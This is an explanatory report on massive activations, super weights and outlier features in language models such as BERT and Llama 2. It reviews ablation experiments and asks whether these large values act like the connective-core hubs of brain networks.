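# Massive activations, super weights and outlier features as candidate hubs in language models

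## What a hub is, and how a language model could have one

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers set during training, and its activations are numbers it computes anew for each text. Nearly all of these numbers matter very little individually, but a few matter a great deal. Many trained models have massive activations, which are single values a thousand or more times the size of the median. Some also have a super weight, a single parameter whose removal makes the output nonsense. Outlier features are milder and more widespread. They are fixed positions in the model's internal vectors that hold unusually large values for many words and in many layers.

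Neuroscientists call a brain region a hub if it links many specialised regions that have few links to each other. Losing a hub cuts those regions off from one another, which explains how losing a small part can do outsized damage. The large values in language models could be hubs in the same sense, forming a small core through which the rest of the network communicates. They could also be by-products of training and of the arithmetic that keeps a model's numbers within range. Removing them could be disastrous in either case, so telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how the models work and a definition of a hub based on more than the damage its loss causes.

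### How a transformer works

The transformer is the standard design for a language model. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token a list of numbers called its hidden state. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model family that Meta released in 2023, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A channel is one fixed position in that list, such as the 700th number.

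The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each reads a rescaled copy of it, computes an update and adds the update on:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

The running total $x$ is the residual stream. After twenty layers, the number in each channel is its starting value plus forty contributions. A large number that an early block adds to a channel stays there until a later block adds its negative.

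Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query $q$ with the keys $K$ of all the tokens in view, turns the matches into weights, and outputs the weighted average of their values $V$:

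$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. A head therefore always has to attend to something. In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that all the others can attend to.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It expands the 4,096 channels into 11,008 inner values, called neurons, with a nonlinear function, then compresses them back to 4,096 with a final matrix, the down-projection. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of this matrix sets how strongly neuron $j$ contributes to channel $i$. A super weight is a single one of the matrix's roughly 45 million entries.

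The rescaling that comes before each block is, in most recent models, RMSNorm. It divides the hidden state by its root-mean-square size:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2+\varepsilon}}$$

The number of channels is $d$, the gain $g_i$ is a learned multiplier for channel $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Older models such as BERT use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean.) Because the divisor depends on every channel, changing one channel rescales all the others. If all 4,096 channels have size 1, the divisor is 1. Raising one channel to 1,000 raises the divisor to about 15.7, so the next block receives the other 4,095 channels at roughly a sixteenth of their former size. Setting the large channel to zero then makes the others about sixteen times larger, so one channel can disrupt everything downstream even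 if it carries no information.

The usual measure of such upsets is perplexity. Over a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Even guessing over Llama 2's vocabulary would score 32,000, and confident wrong guesses can score worse still.

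### Hubs in brain networks

Neuroscientists look for hubs by treating the brain as a graph, in which the nodes are neurons or regions and the links are the fibres between them. A node's degree is its number of links. Brain graphs divide into modules, which are groups of nodes with many links inside the group and few to the outside. These modules often match specialised functions such as vision or hearing. Murray Shanahan defines a hub in *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (2012) as a node that has an unusually high degree or lies on an unusually large number of the short paths between other nodes. Hubs that connect different modules are called connector hubs, and those that connect nodes within one module are called provincial hubs.

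The participation coefficient puts a number on that difference. Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues (2013), in *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, used it on a wiring diagram of the pigeon's forebrain with 52 regions and 344 connections. Their version treats incoming and outgoing links separately:

$$P(i) = 1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_c \left(\frac{k_i^{\text{in}}(c)}{k_i^{\text{in}}}\right)^2+\sum_c \left(\frac{k_i^{\text{out}}(c)}{k_i^{\text{out}}}\right)^2\right)$$

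Each fraction is the share of node $i$'s incoming and outgoing links that connect it to module $c$. A node scores 0 if all its links are to one module, however many links it has, and 0.8 if they are spread evenly over five modules.

A node can have many links without having links to many modules. The highest-degree nodes in a brain often link to each other more densely than chance predicts, forming a group called a rich club. In *The diverse club*, Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito (2017) compared the 53 best-connected of 264 nodes in human brain networks (by total link strength) with the 53 nodes of highest participation coefficient. At most 23% of the nodes belonged to both groups. In simulations, cutting links among the high-participation nodes lengthened paths across the network more than cutting links within the rich club did.

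A central node may not have many links. In *Knotty-Centrality*, Shanahan and Wildie (2012) searched the 4,941-node power grid of the western United States for a compact, densely linked centre. They found four nodes with four to seven links each, while the most connected node in the grid has nineteen. These four accounted for about 4.7% of the network's total betweenness centrality, a count of the shortest paths that run through a node, and none of them belonged to the rich club.

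Shanahan's connective core is a small set of hubs that are central to the whole network and richly linked to each other. He arrived at the idea through global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of how conscious and unconscious processing differ. In that theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and a content becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the rest. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, describe the workspace as "a functional hub of binding and propagation". In his overview *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, Shanahan reasons that if links carry information, a brain that works this way should have regions that collect information from all over the brain and send it back out widely.

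Shanahan proposes that the core has three functions. First, it broadcasts information. When a crow sees a piece of wire, the visual areas change the activity of the core, which then activates processes related to bending things or poking at food. Second, it couples processes that have no direct link, which greatly reduces the wiring needed. Linking all 52 regions of the pigeon forebrain directly in both directions would take 2,652 links, while linking each region to and from one shared hub would take about a hundred. Third, because the core has limited capacity, coalitions of processes compete for it, and one at a time takes over and excludes the others. The wiring has been observed in several species, but the three functions are a hypothesis, and in 2012 Shanahan conceded that existing computer models did not yet address how coalitions form.

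### Where a hub could sit in a transformer

In the brain, wiring is good evidence of which regions communicate, because one region can directly influence another only if a fibre joins them. Shanahan contrasts this with the Internet, where packets can take many routes and the cables are weak evidence of who is exchanging what. A transformer is closer to the Internet, because every block can read from and write to all 4,096 channels, so every channel has the same degree in the wiring diagram. Channels differ only in their learned weights and activity, so a search for hubs has to measure those.

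The residual stream is a broadcast medium, since whatever one block adds is available to every later block. This follows from the architecture and is true even of a network with random weights. The more interesting possibility is that training turns a few channels, or the hidden states of a few tokens, into a core within the stream. Within a single pass, this core would carry information only from earlier layers to later ones, whereas the brain's core receives from and sends to the same regions.

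Attention heads, like massive activations, are candidate hubs. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas, Shanahan and colleagues (2026) treated attention heads as nodes and statistical dependence between their activities as links. They selected heads by their relations to other heads, without regard to unusual size.

### Lesions with a matched control

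The natural way to test a suspected hub is to remove it and compare the harm with that from removing other parts of the network. Without the comparison, the result means little, because removing any part does some harm.

Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, ran such a comparison on the wiring diagrams of four nervous systems. From each diagram, they calculated how strongly the activity of every pair of nodes would correlate if random fluctuations spread along the links. Their score, functional complexity, is near 0 when all nodes act independently or all act in unison, and rises towards 1 as the correlations spread across the range between those extremes. They deleted every link between members of the rich club and recomputed the score. Then they made 100,000 random lesions in each network, each deleting the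 same number of links but none between rich-club members.

| Network | Score, intact | Score without rich-club links | Change | Random lesions with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a worm) | 0.905 | 0.884 | −2.32% | none |
| Cat | 0.658 | 0.641 | −2.60% | 1.5% |
| Macaque | 0.646 | 0.615 | −4.80% | none |
| Human | 0.588 | 0.579 | −1.52% | 22% |

In the worm, the cat and the macaque, links between hubs matter modestly more than other links. In the human network they may not, because more than a fifth of the random lesions did more harm than cutting the links between hubs. Without the random lesions as a control, the human result would have seemed to show the same effect as the other three.

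A control for hub removal can match the number of neurons removed or the number of synapses. Jagdev, Bertram and Yu (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks*, used both. From a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, they removed the 7.5% of excitatory neurons with the most connections, and compared this with removing equally many random neurons or equally many random synapses. After a brief stimulus, the intact network peaked at about 50 spikes per second per neuron. It still reached about 38 without the random synapses, but only about 10 without the hubs, and took twice as long to get there. The effect is much larger than in the animal networks, but the modellers had built the hubs in from the start, so the experiment shows the effect of removing hubs from a network known to have them.

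The apparent damage also depends on how it is measured. *Simulated rich club lesioning in brain networks* (2014) reports that removing rich-club links reduced communicability 9.5 times as much as removing links between peripheral regions, but barely changed the average length of the shortest paths. Communicability counts indirect routes between nodes as well as the shortest ones.

### Why damage alone does not identify a hub

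A well-controlled lesion experiment can still mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, an early home-computer chip that engineers understand completely. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". Working in a simulation accurate down to each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

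For 1,560 transistors, the lesion stopped all three games. For 200 it stopped two games, for 186 it stopped exactly one, and for 1,565 it made no difference. (The published counts add up to one transistor too many.) The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program may use, so knowing which games fail reveals little about what a transistor does. A neuroscientist with only these results could mistakenly conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The 44% whose loss stopped all three games can't all be hubs, because many ordinary parts are indispensable in a device with little redundancy.

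Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor by holding it permanently "on" rather than removing it. A lesion in a simulation always replaces the normal value with another, and the choice of that value can decide the result.

The power supply is a clearer example because it takes no part in the computation. Its voltage is the same whichever game is running, and a battery with the same voltage would work just as well. Yet disconnecting it stops every game, and every part of the chip depends on it, so it ranks as the most important component in the machine by both damage and number of dependants.

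That swap has an exact counterpart in language models. Write a unit's value on a given token as $a = \mu + \delta$, where $\mu$ is its average over many texts and $\delta$ is the departure from that average. Zero ablation sets $a$ to 0, which removes both parts, while mean replacement sets $a$ to $\mu$, which removes only $\delta$. If zero ablation breaks a model and mean replacement leaves it intact, the model depended on the constant $\mu$, which cannot carry information about the text because it never varies. In the RMSNorm arithmetic, for example, a channel stuck at 1,000 keeps all the others at a sixteenth of the size they would otherwise have, and later weights have adapted to that scale.

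If a value is huge on the first token and small elsewhere, its average over all tokens is wrong for every token, so mean replacement has to use the average over the tokens where the spike occurs. Even then, it tests only whether the spike's exact size matters. Later blocks could still use the spike's location, for instance to identify the first token.

### Four tests for a connective core

No published study sets out criteria for deciding whether a large activation or weight belongs to a connective core. The four tests below are this report's own, drawn from Shanahan's description.

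1. Removing the unit does far more damage than removing matched units.
2. Replacing the unit by its average also does damage.
3. Many different components write to the unit, and many different components read from it.
4. Comparable models trained without such units perform worse.

The first test follows from the core's central position. If much of the communication between specialised parts passes through a few units, removing those units must reduce performance more than removing others. "Matched" should mean the same number of units, of the same kind and preferably in the same layer. For an unusually large value, a perfect match may not exist, because it would have to be equally large but have an ordinary role.

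The second test, which follows from broadcast and competition, is that the core's state must depend on which coalition has won. Otherwise there is nothing to broadcast. The power supply passes the first test but fails this one.

The third test comes from coupling, and it requires both funnelling in and fanning out. A computer's clock passes the first two tests, since its signal alternates all the time, so freezing it at its average voltage stops the machine, and nearly everything on the chip depends on it. It fails the third because no adder or register ever changes the clock, so it cannot carry a result from one part of the chip to another. The parts a hub connects must also do different jobs. Twenty readers that all do the same job would make a provincial hub at best, as measured by the participation coefficient.

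The fourth test addresses Shanahan's main claim, that a brain's capacity to combine its resources depends on having a pronounced core. The test is to train a second model without the unit, so that it can develop another way to work. Ablation can't settle the question because it damages a model that has already adapted to the unit. If the second model does just as well, the unit was dispensable, even if removing it from the first model was catastrophic. However, the second model may still have a core made of other, less conspicuous parts.

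## Outlier dimensions in BERT and outlier features in larger models

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is trained to fill in masked words, and every token can attend to every other token in the passage. Researchers can usually delete 30 to 40% of the parameters in such models with little loss. But in *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that setting just 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters to zero severely degraded its performance.

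### Disabling two channels in BERT

BERT normalizes at a different point from the newer models described above. A block first adds its update to the hidden state, and LayerNorm then rescales the sum, so the next block receives the rescaled version:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-m}{s}+\beta_i$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's channels, and the scaling factor $\gamma_i$ and bias $\beta_i$ are learned parameters of channel $i$. If both are far from their typical values, the channel will hold unusual values on most tokens, whatever the text.

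Kovaleva and colleagues searched the last LayerNorm of each layer for such channels, which they called outlier dimensions. A channel qualified if its scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 channels qualified, numbers 308 and 381. The researchers loosened the rule to a third of the layers for BERT-large, and to two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT.

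To disable a channel, they set its scaling factor and bias to zero in every layer, which makes the channel's value exactly zero at the end of each layer. In BERT-base, this changes 24 parameters per channel. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen channels and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the loss on masked words, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

| Model | Outlier channels | Loss, intact | Random channels disabled | Outlier channels disabled |
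|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Perplexity roughly doubles in BERT-small and rises from about 7 to about 2,600 in RoBERTa. In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, the damaged RoBERTa fills the gap in "comedy, [action], and horror" with "dinner" and even garbles words that were not masked.

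Disabling the two channels also damaged BERT-base models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a particular task. On MNLI, where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell by 27.9 points from 84.1%. When Kovaleva and colleagues instead disabled the channels before fine-tuning, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, and none of the nine scores they reported fell by more than 2.9. A short period of training was enough for the rest of the network to work nearly as well without them. This is a first hint about the fourth test, although the channels had been in place during the model's original training.

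A channel with large values isn't necessarily important at every layer. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for channels that dominate cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two hidden states are. In two late layers of XLNet, another model of that generation, a single channel accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. Yet zeroing the dominant channels in the final layer barely changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2. The mismatch between a channel's contribution to similarity and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that disabling BERT's outliers in the last layer alone did little, and that the damage grew as they included earlier layers. The harm seems to build up through later layers.

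### Word frequency as an explanation

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the experiment and looked for a cause. Some channels met the size rule but didn't matter much, so the team also required that disabling a channel reduce accuracy on MNLI by at least five times the usual amount. Averaged over five fine-tuned copies of BERT-base, disabling channels 308 and 381 lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random channels left it at 84.5%.

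Their explanation starts from a few words making up much of any text. They ran BERT-base on Wikipedia articles and correlated each channel's value with how common the token was in text resembling BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher for the two outlier channels than for random ones. For channel 381, it peaked in the middle layers, and disabling the channel did the most damage in layers 4 to 6. Channel 308 fits the explanation less well, because its values followed frequency most closely in the early layers, while disabling it hurt word prediction most in the late ones.

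Disabling the outliers also made BERT fill the gaps with common words more often and rare words less often. Many of BERT's heads attend mainly to punctuation and to special tokens such as the separator that marks the end of a sentence, all of which are very frequent. In an example from layer 10, this attention pattern vanished when the outliers were disabled. Puccetti and colleagues hypothesize that the model fails because its heads can no longer focus on the special tokens.

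To test whether frequency causes the outliers, which correlations can't show, they trained BERT-medium three times from the same starting weights. The first run had a separator after every sentence. The second had one only after every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. The third kept the separators but replaced half of the occurrences of common words with random rare ones.

| Training text | MNLI accuracy, intact | Without the most damaging outlier |
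|---|---|---|
| Separator after each sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common words made rarer | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The third run supports the frequency explanation, because flattening the word distribution nearly removed the effect. But flattening also corrupted the text and produced a worse model, and Puccetti and colleagues concede that a weaker model may have less performance to lose. The second run is hard to reconcile with explanations that centre on the separator, because making the separator rarer left the model with an even more damaging outlier. They suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one.

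The researchers also found outliers in an image model, where disabling two channels cut accuracy on a 100-way classification task from 92.5% to 84.9%. They found none in models of protein sequences and speech, and attributed this to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 symbols. But an image model has no common or rare words, so word frequency can hardly be the whole cause.

### Outlier features in larger models

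Engineers noticed the problem in larger models because outliers interfere with quantization, the practice of storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory. An 8-bit scheme may map every value to a whole number from −127 to 127. If the largest magnitude is 60, the steps are about 0.47 apart, and any value within about 0.24 of zero is rounded to zero, so a few channels with large values can erase much of the information in the others.

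In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) defined an outlier feature as a channel with values of magnitude 6.0 or more in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. Later work adopted this definition, whose thresholds are practical choices. Quantization stopped hurting perplexity once Dettmers and colleagues handled all values above 6 separately, and they set the two percentages so that only one channel in their smallest model would qualify.

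They examined ten models. The Fairseq models below are Meta's, and GPT-J comes from the research group EleutherAI.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Token positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| Fairseq | 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| Fairseq | 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
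| GPT-J | 6.0 billion | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Fairseq | 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Fairseq | 13 billion | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, when the outliers spread to every layer. But the 6-billion and 6.7-billion models come from different developers, and among Meta's models the shift could have happened anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the spread against perplexity instead of size, the jump became a smooth curve, which suggests that outlier features develop as models get better at prediction, however that improvement comes about.

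Zeroing these few channels raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random channels. It also lowered the largest attention weight that a head gave to any token from about 40% to about 20% on average, whereas zeroing random channels lowered that weight by at most 0.3%.

Outlier features occur in different channels from massive activations and are much smaller, at 3 to 20 times the largest values in other channels. They also stay large on most tokens, which is why the Qwen team later called such channels residual sinks.

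*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) traces such channel-wide outliers to the normalization step, where the learned gain makes more and more channels stand out. This favours the view that the outliers are a by-product but doesn't prove it, because a gain of 10 amplifies both a channel's constant part and its variation. A channel could therefore be large because of normalization and still carry information.

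### What the values encode

The clearest evidence that some outlier channels carry information about a text comes from Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They defined an outlier as a channel whose variance is at least five times the average. They fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Then they kept only the highest-variance channel of each model's final output and classified each text by whether that channel's value was above or below a threshold.

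Using only one channel barely reduced GPT-2's accuracy. The channel classified film reviews with 91.69% accuracy, against 91.77% for the full model, and averaged 79.7% over the five tasks, against 81.9%. The average fell from 85.4% to 80.1% in ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, from 83.6% to 69.4% in BERT itself, and from 88.2% to 71.2% in RoBERTa. Results could also vary widely between tasks in the same model. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the single channel matched the full model exactly on one task and scored below chance on another.

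Word frequency can't explain the GPT-2 result, because whether a review is positive depends on the whole text, not on how common its words are. But the two findings don't really conflict. Puccetti and colleagues based the frequency account on BERT and RoBERTa, where the top channel did poorly on the tasks. Rudman and colleagues chose channels that varied a lot, so they were more likely to find informative ones. Fine-tuning on a yes-or-no question also pushes the final hidden state towards a single distinction, which a high-variance channel can easily pick up. It is less clear what the same channel represents without that fine-tuning.

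Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, studied general-purpose chat models with no such extra step. They zeroed the channels of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B one at a time, in every layer, and scored the models on exam questions in 57 subjects. Zeroing the most damaging channel for each subject cut Qwen's average accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Zeroing the tenth most damaging lowered it by only 4.3 points.

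Some of the large channels responded to the topic. In Gemma's channel 334, the largest values in a question about cellular respiration fell on the start marker (2,048) and the first word (324), followed by "biology", "Krebs" and "cellular" at 137 to 147. Across the biology questions, 84% of the 100 strongest responses were to biological terms, while in mathematics questions the same channel responded most to mathematical terms. Biology questions contain many biological terms, so the 84% means little without knowing their share of the text as a whole. Zeroing the channel removes both the spike on the start marker and the response to the topic, so the resulting damage doesn't show which of the two the model needed.

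Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) reported a different kind of frequency effect in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They looked only at the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and counted a channel as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 texts was among the most extreme 1% in the layer. This gave 4 to 38 channels per model. Zeroing them cut next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, but by less than half a point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Zeroing random channels never cut accuracy by more than 0.1%.

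A model's last step is to score every token in the vocabulary, and each channel adds to each score. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier channels added about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies its odds by roughly 150 relative to a token without the boost. They added about as much to "the" when the model predicted "States", so the other 5,084 channels had to outweigh them. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers "act like a constant term" that favors common words, and that the rest of the hidden state corrects for this.

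This is the opposite of the effect in BERT, where removing the outliers made common words more frequent in the output. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the different architecture and selection rule may explain the difference. Most of the channels they identified are outliers only near the end of the network, where few later blocks could read them, so they look more like part of the output stage than a medium of communication.

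Large values could also affect where information flows without being part of that information. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that large values are concentrated in the queries and keys of attention heads, which determine where a head attends, but not in the value vectors. They report that these large values are critical when a model has to use information given in the text.

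### The first two tests

Most of these channels pass the first test, since removing them does far more damage than removing random ones. Kovaleva and colleagues and Dettmers and colleagues chose channels by size and then measured the harm, so their results are not circular. The result is partly circular for Puccetti and colleagues, whose definition includes the damage, and for Roh and colleagues, who ranked channels by it. Roh and colleagues used only 50 questions per subject, so some of their smaller drops could be chance, although a drop of 51 points could not.

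Random channels are a weak control for unusually large ones, and only Kovaleva and colleagues tried a closer match. In BERT-base they zeroed the 24 largest LayerNorm biases anywhere in the model, along with their scaling factors. The loss rose from 2.30 to 3.42, about half as far as when they zeroed the same number of pairs in the two outlier channels. Size therefore explains part of the damage, and having the large parameters in the same channel layer after layer explains more. (Some of the largest biases may belong to the outlier channels, in which case the true gap is wider.)

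The second test remains open, because all these removal experiments set channels to zero rather than to their average. In BERT, zeroing $\beta_i$ removes a number that is the same on every token, so some of what was lost could not have carried information. Rudman and colleagues' experiment does not settle it either. It shows that a channel contains the answer, but they found other channels that also contained it, so the model might perform just as well without one of them.

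The last-layer outliers that Macocco and colleagues describe would probably not qualify as hubs, because they add about the same amount in every context. The evidence for other channels is mixed. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of current models, subtracted each channel's mean and found that the most variable channel still accounted for about 9% of all variance on average.

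If variance were spread equally across 4,096 channels, each would have about 0.02% of it. The measured share ranged from 1% to 17% across the models in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*. A few extreme tokens can inflate a channel's variance, as the start marker would in Gemma's channel 334.

Dettmers and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model shows why the outcome is hard to predict. In its most common outlier feature, the median outlier value was −58 and the middle half of the values lay between −63 and −45. Most of the value is therefore a constant that mean replacement would preserve. But the middle half still spans 18 units, more than twice the 7-unit range, from −3.5 to 3.5, in which ordinary channels usually stay.

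## Massive activations in Llama 2: set to zero and set to their average

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 depends on its largest activations because they vary with the text or only because they are present. They set these activations first to zero and then to their average. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median for the same text and layer.

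### Four values among 40,000

A sentence of about ten tokens produces roughly 40,000 activations per layer in Llama-2-7B, and at most four of them are massive. These lie in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or newline. A text with neither has only two massive activations. The values appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly the same until layer 30. In Llama-2-13B, the massive activations lie in channels 2100 and 4743 and only on the first token, whatever that token is.

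In other models, massive activations also occur in a few fixed channels, but not always on so few tokens. In Mixtral-8x7B, where the largest reaches 7,100, they also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". Sun and colleagues suggest that such tokens are convenient for storing a constant because overwriting them loses little meaning.

The table gives the average and standard deviation of each massive activation over 100 texts, to show how constant the values are. It also includes two ordinary positions for comparison.

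| Position, ranked by magnitude | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 |
| Second largest | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | −787.8 ± 8.0 |
| Top 10% | 0.0 ± 0.5 | −0.3 ± 0.8 |
| Median | 0.2 ± 0.3 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

The standard deviation of the massive activations is about 5.5% of their size in the smaller model and 1% in the larger one, while that of ordinary activations exceeds their average. But the smaller model's standard deviation of 141 is hundreds of times the size of a typical activation, which seems large enough to carry plenty of information.

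Normalization removes most of that room. In Llama-2-7B, the two large values on the first token alone make the RMSNorm divisor about 46. Before the learned gains are applied, dividing by 46 turns the large values into roughly 55 and −32, and an ordinary 0.2 into 0.004. If both large values grow by 5%, the divisor also grows by 5%, so the next block receives the same two values. In each model, the two values have nearly the same relative spread, as they would if they rose and fell together. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the variance across texts in Llama-2-7B after normalization. It was about 0.0001 for the channels of a spike token, against about 1 for ordinary tokens.

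Sun and colleagues also provide the evidence that massive activations and outlier features occupy different channels. They applied Dettmers and colleagues' definition of outlier features to the two Llama models, requiring a channel to meet it in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier features in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, none of them in a channel with massive activations. Two channels picked at random would also miss so few outlier features about 99% of the time, so the lack of overlap could be due to chance. But it does show that channels 1415 and 2533 are unremarkable on the great majority of tokens, so if massive activations form a hub, the hub is one or two tokens rather than a channel.

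### Zero against average

Sun and colleagues intervened once in each forward pass, on the output of the layer where the massive activations first appear (layer 2 in the smaller model, layer 4 in the larger). They set only those activations to zero or to their average, then let the remaining layers run as usual. They computed the averages from 100 texts in RedPajama, an open training dataset. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and accuracy on five tests of reading, common sense and science.

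| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Llama-2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama-2-7B | Set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
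| Llama-2-13B | Set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

With the massive activations set to zero, both models do no better than guessing. Guessing would average about 40%, because three of the tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. The infinite perplexity probably reflects the limits of the number format. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B with a slightly different set-up, and perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.13 to 8,977.

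As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and this did not harm the model. The control is weak because zeroing a median activation changes it by only about 0.2, while zeroing a massive one can change it by 2,557. Replacing the massive activations with their mean is a better comparison in one respect, since it alters the same activations in the same layer as zeroing them does. On a typical text, it changes the largest one by about 100, roughly 500 times the median, and the model's predictions hardly change.

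Llama 2 needs the constant part of its massive activations but not their variation. They therefore pass the first test for a connective core and fail the second, as a chip's power supply would.

### Beyond one layer

Overwriting the values once may not keep them constant in later layers, because later blocks add updates to the spike token that could depend on the text. The token's other 4,094 channels also keep their normal values in this experiment, so they could still carry information.

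Chen and colleagues tested both possibilities while developing a quantization method. They set the spike tokens to zero at the layer where the spike would form. In each of the following layers, they gave the attention block a fixed key and value for those tokens, averaged over 64 texts. Near the end of the network, they restored a stored average of the token's hidden state. At normal precision, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.48, and its average accuracy on eight tests stayed at 62.44%. Llama-2-70B's perplexity rose from 3.32 to 3.33. Other tokens receive information from a spike token only through attention, so almost everything they receive from it in those layers can be a constant.

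Setting the massive activations to their average worked slightly less well in Mistral-7B, where perplexity rose from 5.32 to 5.35 and accuracy fell from 66.89% to 65.84%. Either the token carries a little information in that model, or a few stored averages don't fully capture the constants the model uses.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar constancy in Qwen3-4B, a newer model with no special start-of-text token. Once the massive activation had formed, the first token's hidden state pointed in nearly the same direction across different tasks. They argue that this rigidity hurts the model by making attention less responsive to context. Masking some of the channels that normalization amplifies most, just before attention, raised a fine-tuned model's scores on five tests by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The gains are small, but they suggest that the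 model does not need the full fixed value in every layer.

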